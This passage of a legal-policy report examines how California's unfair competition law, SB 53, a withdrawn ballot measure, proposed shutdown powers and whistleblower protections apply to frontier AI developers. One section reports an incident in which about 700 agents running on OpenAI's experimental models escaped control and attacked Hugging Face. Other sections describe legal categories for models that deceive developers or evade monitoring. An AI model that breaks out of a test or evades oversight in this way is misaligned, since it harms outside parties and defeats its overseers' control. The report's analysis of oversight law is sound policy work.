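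Private groups can use the same law to ask for an injunction if they have lost money or property because of the practice. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco, seeking to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from causing harm with frontier AI. Every defendant belongs to a corporate group with its headquarters or a major AI laboratory in the Bay Area. The nonprofits did not sue Microsoft or Amazon, but this may be because they consider other companies closer to the frontier, rather than because of where the two are based.

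Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of many people, and it lets a court order the responsible company to remove the danger. It also applies to companies based outside California. The state's cities and counties used it against lead paint makers, including one based in Texas, and settled for $305 million in 2019. The difficult question in a case against an AI developer would be whether its tests endanger Californians, wherever its laboratory is.

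California's labor code applies mainly to people who work in the state, wherever their employer has its headquarters. It generally does not protect an engineer in Austin who works for a San Francisco company. Charity law gives California's attorney general power over nonprofits that operate or hold charitable assets in the state, including ones incorporated in Delaware. This matters most for OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company.

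Taxes affect the cost of moving out of California, but they give state officials little power over how a particular company tests its models. Since 2013, California has divided most companies' taxable income among states by where they make their sales, so a developer that moved to Texas but kept its California customers would owe about the same corporate income tax. The state would lose income tax on the salaries and stock awards of employees who left, and the company would lose California's tax credit for research done in the state.

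### The same false statement from San Francisco and from Texas

Suppose two developers each tell customers that people constantly supervise every test of their unreleased models, and both know this is untrue. One directs its business and does its research in San Francisco. The other is incorporated and based in Texas and has no staff in California, but sells subscriptions there.

If a San Francisco company and a Texas company both mislead Californians, California's unfair competition law applies to both. In 1999, a California appeals court held that the law can also protect people outside the state when the wrongful conduct happened in California, but not when the people and the conduct were both outside the state. An Ohio customer might be able to use the law against the San Francisco company but not the Texas one. The attorney general could also argue for counting more violations against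 the San Francisco company.

If the attorney general sues, a California court can hear the case against either company. The San Francisco company has no serious objection to jurisdiction. The Texas company could object but would probably lose, because it chose to sell to Californians and the claim concerns what it told them. If customers sue, the Texas company can also try to move the case to federal court and then to Texas. xAI has tried to have suits transferred to Texas, so far with little success. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California found the clause requiring users to sue in Texas too inconspicuous. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI also failed to transfer a suit over fake sexual images. A more prominent clause might bind users but not the attorney general,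 who has not agreed to it.

The company's location matters most when the state has to prove that the statement was false. Anyone can read the statement, but evidence of whether people really supervised the tests would come from the company's engineers and internal records. The attorney general can question engineers in San Francisco before deciding whether to sue, but may be able to question engineers in Texas only after filing a case, with the help of a Texas court.

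If California wins, it can collect penalties from both companies and bar them from repeating the claim to Californians. A judge could also order the San Francisco company to supervise its tests, since the testing happens in the state. The Texas company could reply that it will stop making the claim in California, and that the state has no authority over how a Texas laboratory works. That argument might fail if the tests endangered Californians, but it would be much stronger than any argument about location the San Francisco company could make.

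| Power | Connection to California that it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Hear any claim, from anywhere | Headquarters or incorporation |
| Keep Californians' state-law suits out of federal court | Usually headquarters or incorporation |
| Hear claims about products used in California | Sales or users |
| Penalize misleading statements to Californians | Sales or users |
| Tax corporate income | Mainly sales |
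| Demand company documents | Headquarters, or business related to the inquiry |
| Compel a witness to testify in California | The witness lives there |
| Search an office or arrest an executive for contempt | The office or executive is there |
| Apply labor law | The employee works there |
| Supervise a charity | The charity operates or has assets there |

Only the first two powers depend on headquarters in the strict legal sense, and the first adds little when a developer has harmed Californians. The state gets more useful leverage from a company's staff and records in California. A company that moved its executives to Texas but kept its researchers in Palo Alto would remain almost as exposed. To escape that exposure, it would also have to move its laboratory, and California could still penalize it for what it told customers in the state.

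## What triggers SB 53 and California's other frontier AI rules

### A definition with no location test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as any person, including a company, that has trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run count toward the total. A developer's duties do not depend on where it is or where it sells. A frontier developer becomes a large one if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. That revenue can come from any country and any line of business, so a small laboratory owned by Alphabet would be a large frontier developer from its first qualifying training run.

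SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, who could be anywhere. The Legislature could have written a narrower test, as it had before. The summary at the head of the bill describes an earlier California law that requires developers to document their training data if they make a system publicly available "to Californians for use", and SB 53 has no such phrase.

Read literally, the definition includes a company in Paris that has never had a customer in California. A California court would probably not apply it that broadly, because the state's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the Legislature clearly meant it to. A headquarters in the state does not always overcome this presumption. In 2011 the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to Oracle's failure to pay overtime to instructors from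 Colorado and Arizona for work outside California. Oracle was then based in Redwood City, and its managers had decided at headquarters that the instructors did not qualify for overtime. The court held that the violation was the failure to pay, not the adoption of a mistaken policy.

SB 53 mostly regulates what a company's management does or fails to do, such as writing and publishing a framework and sending reports. When managers in San Francisco neglect these duties, the violation happens in California, and the developer can hardly argue that the law doesn't apply to it. Microsoft could argue that its failure happened in Redmond, Washington. The state would reply that Microsoft sells to Californians, that a serious incident elsewhere could hurt them, and that the act requires courts to construe it liberally. California might well win, but it would first have to litigate whether the act reaches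 Microsoft's conduct, a question that barely arises with OpenAI or Anthropic.

The revenue threshold weakens SB 53 where a developer's presence in California matters most. A Palo Alto laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing is only an ordinary frontier developer under the law, unless its affiliates have enough revenue. Such a laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework or report to the state any risks from its internal use of models, however much computing power it uses.

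SB 53 also keeps this power at the state level. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot add such a rule.

### What sets off each duty

The last column of the table is a judgment about which connection to California would most help the state enforce the duty. The other columns follow the statute.

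| Duty | Who owes it | What sets it off | Most useful connection for enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Training a frontier model while above the revenue threshold | Sales or presence for publication; presence for checking that the company follows it |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Making a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party | Sales to Californians |
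| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Assessing that risk, with summaries due every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Presence |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | All frontier developers | Discovering the incident | Presence for incidents inside a laboratory; sales for those involving customers |
| Disclose an imminent danger within 24 hours | All frontier developers | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Presence, or danger to people in California |
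| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers on catastrophic risk; large ones also on their frameworks | Making the statement | Sales for claims made to Californians; presence for evidence that they are false |

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. SB 53 does not specify the standards, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, so the company chooses them. But a large developer must comply with what it has published, so the attorney general can enforce promises that were once voluntary. The developer can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that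 finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore drop it openly without breaking this part of the law.

The transparency report is the duty most like an ordinary product rule, because it applies only when a developer deploys a model. The basic report contains little more than a release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to an outside company mainly for help developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment.

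Large developers send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need to know. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They cover only what the company chose to assess, and the act gives the office no explicit power to inspect a laboratory. Officials who suspected an omission would need the attorney general to issue subpoenas.

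The incident rule covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens. But the definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage;
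- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Depending on the danger, that authority might be a police force or safety agency outside California.

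As written, the ban on false statements would cover a misleading claim that a San Francisco developer made to investors in New York or regulators in Brussels, because it is not limited to what a company tells Californians or customers. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A $1 million penalty equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, or about 35 minutes' rent on Anthropic's Memphis data center. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a report 30 days late is one violation or 30.

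Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53, but the act sets no civil penalty when they break its transparency and reporting rules. The attorney general may be able to sue them under the state's unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

SB 53 also doesn't let officials stop a noncompliant developer from selling in California. In the earlier cost model, a company that breaks the law risks a fine and bad publicity, but not its California profits. The state has therefore not fully used its leverage over market access.

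The incident rule was too narrow to cover the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites the attorney general's complaint for a count of about 700 agents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The rule's definition of an incident helps explain why. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and damage seems not to have reached the scale of $1 billion. The last category, deception of the developer, comes closest, but it requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is at least arguable whether agents breaking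 out of a cybersecurity test met that requirement.

When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, the complaint's caption cited the older unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Besides penalties, Xinhua reports, the state is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to end the alleged practices. SB 53's penalty section provides for none of these three remedies. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

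### The ballot measure with a location test

Unlike SB 53, the withdrawn *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026; ballot initiative 25-0034) would have regulated only companies that did enough frontier AI research in the state. A company would also have had to control a sufficiently capable AI system and meet two of six measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and annual AI research spending above $500 million. A Palo Alto laboratory with no revenue could easily meet the size requirement but would escape SB 53's heaviest duties.

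The measure would have created a commission with power over research itself. Companies that the commission had certified as following the best safety practices in the industry could make their systems more capable after 14 days' notice. Others would have had to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could delay them for up to 180 days if a certified competitor had shown that better safeguards were feasible. It could not use these delays to hold back the whole industry. In an emergency, it could issue an order that took effect immediately and initially lasted 14 days.

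Under the proposal, a company that expanded a system's capabilities in defiance of an order could be fined up to 20 percent of its California revenue during the violation. On $2 billion of revenue, the fine could reach $400 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Executives who knowingly authorized violations could be fined up to $1 million each time, and the most serious willful conduct carried two to six years in prison. The proposal covered companies based on their presence in California and tied its largest fines to their revenue there.

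The measure included provisions against avoidance, but they would not have stopped every company. The commission could disregard a transaction designed primarily to evade the measure "while maintaining California operations", and a company could not escape by splitting its work between affiliates if their combined operations met the definition. These clauses would have helped against a developer that moved its researchers to a new subsidiary in California, but much less against one that moved them to Texas. A company had to give 90 days' notice before moving its principal AI research out of California or transferring major AI assets to an entity the law did not cover, and the commission could impose conditions on "such transfers". It is unclear whether that phrase covered moving researchers or only handing over assets. If it covered both, companies would have had a strong reason to challenge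 it.

The measure also let developers comply by adding safeguards for California users only, without changing a model's training or capabilities for anyone outside the state. The commission could require changes to training as a condition of approval only if the training used California infrastructure or data taken unlawfully from California users. A San Francisco team running a training job in Memphis, for example, would usually have been free from such conditions. Since developers train many of their models in other states, this limit would have given up much of the leverage California gets from having the researchers nearby.

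California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), considered relocation possible but did not predict whether the measure would cause it. In a letter to the attorney general signed jointly with the Department of Finance, it wrote that companies could change their research, development or investment decisions in response to the measure. This could affect tax revenue if it changed profits or employment in the state, but the letter called that outcome "uncertain". The two agencies estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would generally cover.

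The measure never went to a vote. The state issued its official title and summary on February 4, 2026, and on February 26 Hackeling (2026) notified election officials in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* that the proponent, Alexander Oldham, had withdrawn it from circulation. The notice gives no reason.

### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. None of the seven developers in the earlier table is headquartered in either state, so both states must rely mostly on sales to their residents when they deal with a company in San Francisco.

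The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It would have covered a San Francisco developer that had New York users, or one that served nobody in the state but did some of its development there. A company that ended both activities would no longer be covered. Ending activities in California would not take a company outside SB 53's definitions, because they cover developers that train a large enough model anywhere. Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act's penalties are slightly heavier than SB 53's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

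Illinois officials would face the same practical problem as New York's, whatever connection to the state their statute requires. They can require a developer to publish a framework, but to check whether the company follows it, they would need evidence from employees and records that are mostly in California.

The requirements are becoming more alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with international rules and identifies four measures that recur, including a regularly updated safety framework. It also finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. A developer can meet several such laws with much the same documents, so being the headquarters state gives California little extra power over what the developer publishes. California would have more of an advantage under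 a law that required someone to inspect the developer's work.

### Independent verifiers and the November 2026 proposals

Ziosi describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. So far, California has done more to require disclosure than to set up checks. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

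Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 should increase the supply of qualified assessors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up state certification for independent verification organizations that assess AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Governor of California describes both as rules for those who do the checking, so the laws apply to an assessor because of the work it does. A frontier developer's location matters only if another law requires the developer to hire an assessor.

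The administration's November recommendations would add that requirement. Its Government Operations Agency prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's summary proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would replace much of SB 53's reliance on each company writing its own standards. It could also cover laboratories below the revenue threshold if legislators apply it to every AI company.

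Independent testing during training would make a company's location much more important. Verifiers can test a released model over the internet, but to test an unfinished one they need access to the developer's systems and often to the researchers who understand them. California could secure that access more easily from a developer in San Francisco than from one in Seattle.

The reporting proposal is easier to apply without a local presence. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), and would still have 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. A faster deadline would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, however, because officials said it fell below the threshold. Legislators would have to broaden the definition of an incident to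 change that, and the summary does call for expanded reporting. A deadline that starts on discovery also doesn't help when a company fails to notice an incident. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Developers would also have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their own models. According to Newsweek, the report envisions several layers of intervention, not a single switch. The state could rely on its control over market access to order a company to stop offering a chatbot to Californians, but an order to stop running an unreleased model would depend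 on its authority over the people able to turn the model off. Reaching servers outside the state raises separate problems.

The cap on recursive self-improvement would intrude most on a laboratory's work. The administration uses the term for a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could exceed the limit for months without releasing anything or showing any outside sign of it. To enforce the cap, California would need access to the laboratory's staff and computer logs, which could show how much of the research the models were doing. The cap would also give a developer much more reason than SB 53 does to move its research out of California, since it would limit the work the company most wants to do.

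These powers depend on legislation under the next governor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it after taking office in January. His support makes new legislation more likely, but does not settle which companies it will cover. SB 53 could omit a location test with little legal risk, because few developers would sue to avoid publishing a safety document. They would have much stronger reasons to contest an order to shut down a model or limit research, so lawmakers will need to specify what connection to California is enough for a developer to be covered.

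## Whistleblower protection for employees working in California

Under SB 53, California depends on what developers choose to tell it. If managers skip a test they promised to run, the paperwork may look the same as if they had run it. The employees who were supposed to do the testing are the most likely to notice.

California bars companies from punishing many employees in the state for blowing the whistle to the authorities. Because the protection depends mainly on where a person works, a developer that only sells to Californians has no employees in the state who could use it. The protection can cover SpaceX's AI researchers in Palo Alto even though the company's head office is in Texas. Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View does little to protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London.

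### The protection written for frontier AI

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the California Labor Code. Most of their provisions apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. For example, a small Palo Alto laboratory that is not required to send the state a summary of its internal risks still cannot stop its safety staff from reporting serious risks.

The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", whom the California Legislature defined as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. The text gives some support for covering security engineers, because in the whistleblower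 sections a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The definition that governs a company's own incident reports is narrower.

A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The employee can also report that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the possible harm must reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

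- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Section 1107.2 excludes losses in the value of shares from the $1 billion.

An employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists as recipients. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows a danger or violation, but does not have to tell the company before going to the state. The institute adds that the law does not define "federal authority", so the term may not include members of Congress.

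A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop covered employees from making these reports, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. It must also tell them about their rights. It can post notices in its workplaces and send equivalent ones to new and remote staff, or it can give every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. These requirements make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning or for directors to claim later that they never heard it.

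The institute notes that nothing expressly forbids a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report through the channel, which may be easy if only a few people knew the facts. Employees need only good faith to use the channel but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so someone could use it properly, lose their anonymity and still have no claim under section 1107.1.

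### Section 1102.5 and reports of broken laws

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry and job. According to the text on FindLaw, the law covers reports of suspected violations of federal, state or local law to any government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It also protects employees who testify in an official inquiry or refuse to take part in illegal activity. A report is protected even if making it is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers because their job is often to report problems.

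SB 53 made section 1102.5, the older whistleblower law, much more useful at AI companies. When safety frameworks were voluntary, a company that ignored its own framework often broke no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. A large developer that breaks its framework now violates a state statute. An accountant or product engineer who learns of the violation can report it under that section, even if they are not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

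Section 1102.5 does not apply to company rules that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who violate that confidentiality, but section 1107.1 has no such exception. Almost everything worth reporting about an unreleased model is likely to be secret, so the lack of an exception may be one of the main advantages of being a covered employee. A 2016 federal law gives other employees some protection. It grants immunity under trade secret law to people who disclose secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

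Unlike SB 53, Section 1102.5 prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee for a relative's protected report. The institute criticizes SB 53 for leaving relatives out, observing that spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. The older law fills most of that gap when the report concerns a violation, but not when it concerns a danger that breaks no law.

### One researcher's report, from concern to remedy

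Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether a large developer's models could help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, the company promises to complete these tests before staff use a new model extensively. Managers give a new model to 600 employees when her tests are half finished, and the early results worry her.

Someone whose job is to assess one of the risks the law names is probably a covered employee. She could report that the company has broken its framework, that its model poses a catastrophic danger, or both. The first claim is easier to support, because she can compare the company's published promise with the dates of its tests. The second requires reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm.

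She starts with the anonymous channel. In April the company writes that it is investigating, and in May it writes that it has finished and will change nothing. She then sends her evidence to the attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees can use. Her report is exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The institute warns that the law does not require officials to keep confidential the identity of someone who reports to them.

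With the employee's report, the attorney general can issue a subpoena that names the model, the test and the week managers opened access, which makes a vague answer from the company harder to defend. The state can also seek a penalty if the company broke its framework. If the company had never promised to run the test, there might be no violation, and the institute says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without one. Public nuisance law might give the state another way to act, but the state would have to prove the danger in court.

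Two weeks later the company dismisses her and calls it a restructuring. She can ask a California court for a temporary order, which might return her to her job. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The judge must also consider whether her dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

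To win the full case, a dismissed employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The same test applies under section 1102.5. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers, the California Supreme Court confirmed this in 2022 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, which made such claims harder for employers to defend against.

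An employee could win even if she had misread the framework. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, which CDF Labor Law (2025) describes, a worker thought his employer was breaking California's equal pay law after he read official guidance and spoke to a deputy labor commissioner. The company sent him home when he raised it, then dismissed him. Ogletree Deakins reports that a state appeals court held that a reasonable belief can support a claim under section 1102.5 even if the employee is wrong about the law, and that a jury should decide whether the belief was reasonable. Section 1107.1 uses the same phrase as section 1102.5, "reasonable cause to believe", so courts may well read it the same way.

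The money the researcher could recover depends partly on which law she uses. Remedies under section 1102.5 can include reinstatement, lost wages and penalties, according to a state notice reproduced by LaborLawCenter, as well as damages and attorney fees, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Section 1107.1 provides for injunctions and attorney fees but does not mention damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* assumes that covered employees can claim damages, while Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects litigation over the question. The researcher is safer because she also reported a violation of law. If she had reported only a danger that broke no law, she might have to rely on California's older rule against firing people for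 reasons that violate public policy.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

If a staffing agency employs the researcher and assigns her to the laboratory, section 1102.5 probably still protects her when she reports a violation. It applies to a "client employer", generally a business that uses workers supplied by another company. Section 1107.1 does not mention client employers. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could argue that it covers some contractors, but the law's history weakens that argument. According to an early California Legislature analysis, the bill protected employees and contractors, but a legislative analysis of the later amendments lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

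An independent contractor has a harder case under both sections, because both protect employees. The label in the contract does not decide whether a worker is an employee. California generally presumes that a worker is one unless the company shows otherwise, though the law exempts some professional work. A tester who works full time for two years under a laboratory's direction has a much better argument for employee status than a consultant who advises several companies.

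Outside evaluation companies have the least protection. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut coverage for them at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a serious concern to a regulator. This gap matters because evaluators may see unreleased models and have less to gain from a launch than the developer's own staff. It will matter more if California requires independent testing during training, as the governor's November 2026 proposals recommend.

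### Employees in Texas and London

California has no single rule for deciding which workers its employment laws cover. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020), in which airline crew members asked for pay statements that met California's requirements. They did most of their work outside the state, and United was based elsewhere. The court held that the pay statement law applies to people who do most of their work in California, and to people who do not work mainly in any one state but do some work in California and report there to begin it.

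The court gave no weight to where employees lived or paid taxes. Under this test, a researcher who works mainly at a San Francisco office would be covered even if they lived in Nevada, but a San Francisco resident who works mainly in Nevada would not. The court also stressed that each employment law needs its own analysis, so a connection to California that is enough for one law may not be enough for another.

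It is uncertain whether California's whistleblower protections cover a researcher who works remotely from Texas for a San Francisco developer. The most recent guidance comes from *Saberin v. Alation*, a state appeals court decision of July 30, 2026. A software company headquartered in California had dismissed an employee in Utah after his arrest in Florida. Two executives made the decision while in Illinois, though one normally worked from California, and a human resources employee in California gave some input. According to Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026), the court held that California's limits on the use of arrest records did not apply. A clause in the employee's contract choosing California law did not change the result, because that law includes a presumption that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere.

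The court considered where the decision-makers were and whether anyone in California took a substantive part in the decision. If executives in San Francisco dismissed the Texas researcher for her report, she would have a much stronger claim than the employee in Utah, but she would probably lose if managers in Texas made the decision alone. In *California Court Answers the Question*, Fliegel and Simons advise California employers to be cautious even with staff in other states, because the court did not rely on the employee's residence alone.

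*Saberin* may not control a whistleblower case, because whistleblower laws may have a different reach, as Mayer Brown notes. The researcher could argue that section 1107.1 is meant to protect the public, including Californians, and that it requires notices for covered employees who work remotely. The company would answer that many remote employees live in California, and that the Legislature did not clearly extend the law to other states. Losing would be serious for the researcher, because Texas has no general whistleblower law for employees of private companies.

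An employee in London would have a weaker claim than a colleague in California. In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (2024, via FindLaw), a federal appeals court rejected a section 1102.5 claim by a project manager in Montreal who worked for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary under a contract governed by Canadian law. He had supervisors in the United States and used Oracle's computer systems there. He told Oracle and federal regulators that he suspected the company of defrauding customers, and resigned after it removed him from his project. The court found that too little of the relevant conduct had happened in California and that using servers in the state was not enough.

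British law also protects workers who report dangers to health and safety, but California's attorney general is not among the regulators they can most easily report to. The London researcher could instead share the evidence with a covered employee in San Francisco, who could report it under section 1107.1. The section requires that the danger or violation lie in the developer's activities, but not that the reporting employee have seen it in person. A few well-informed employees in California could therefore tell the state about work in laboratories abroad.

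The table shows how the two sections would probably apply. In every row, the developer is large enough to owe all of SB 53's duties.

| Worker | Can report a violation of SB 53? | Can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researcher in San Francisco | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer in San Francisco with no safety role | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No |
| Agency worker at a San Francisco laboratory | Probably, under section 1102.5 | Doubtful |
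| Independent contractor | Only if legally an employee | Only if legally an employee with a safety role |
| Safety researcher in Texas | Depends largely on who retaliated and where | Depends largely on who retaliated and where |
| Safety researcher employed by a British subsidiary | Probably not | Probably not |

### Contracts that choose another state's law

California Labor Code section 925 largely prevents a company based in Texas from avoiding California's employment law by writing Texas law into the contracts of its Palo Alto staff. An employer cannot make people who live and work primarily in California agree, as a condition of employment, to take a dispute that arose in California to another state or to give up the protection of California law (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 925*). An employee can cancel such a clause, have the case heard in California and ask for attorney fees.

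Courts outside California may also respect section 925. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Court in Minnesota Finds Choice of Law Provision Unenforceable* (2021) reports that a federal judge there ruled for several defendants because the section made the restrictions in their contracts unenforceable. A developer that moved only its head office to Texas therefore could not use new contracts to exempt its California researchers from California employment law.

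Section 925 exempts contracts in which the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the clause on which law or court would apply. This hardly matters for most workers, but leading AI researchers can earn enough to hire lawyers to negotiate their contracts, so the people with the most valuable knowledge may be among the easiest to move outside section 925. The section also allows private arbitration if it takes place in California under California law, so a company may be able to keep a retaliation dispute out of public court.

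### The ban on noncompete agreements

Employees are more likely to report a problem if losing their job would not end their career. California helps by voiding noncompete agreements, which stop people from working for a rival after they leave. The ban, in Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, has narrow exceptions, such as the sale of a business. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI for Anthropic without a waiting period or a need to relocate.

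Since January 1, 2024, a further section has applied the ban regardless of where or when the employee signed the agreement. Courts in other states do not always accept this. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn*, as Mayer Brown describes it, a federal appeals court enforced a Massachusetts company's noncompete against a New Jersey employee who had moved to California after leaving the job. In June 2026, a North Carolina court applied the California rule to cancel a restriction on approaching customers, in a case where the contract specified California law and both the employer and the employee had business links to the state. A researcher who has worked in California throughout has more reliable protection than one who moves there to escape an existing agreement.

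Even with the ban, employees who leave may lose stock they have not yet earned, and they must still keep trade secrets. Former colleagues may also refuse to recommend them. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed after she protested the firing of a colleague on its AI ethics team, later said she had been terrified of never working in technology again.

Being able to change jobs easily may also reduce the number of reports, because a worried employee can take another job and say nothing. The attorney general can still question former employees who remain in California, but investigators first have to know whom to ask.

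### Criticisms of the protections

The most common complaint is that the danger threshold is too high. Luskin calls it difficult to prove, arbitrary and ambiguous. The law protects a report of a danger that breaks no law only if the possible harm passes the threshold, yet few employees could say with confidence whether a failure would injure 40 people or 60. The institute also objects that the harm must come from a single incident. A model that caused hundreds of deaths in separate events might not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims.

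Section 1107.1 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that they reasonably believe creates a specific and substantial danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not yet happened. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, therefore goes further than the text supports in saying that employees have no protection for reporting problems before harm occurs. Several kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm. That definition helps determine which employees are covered and what the company must report, but it does not require employees to wait for deaths before reporting a risk.

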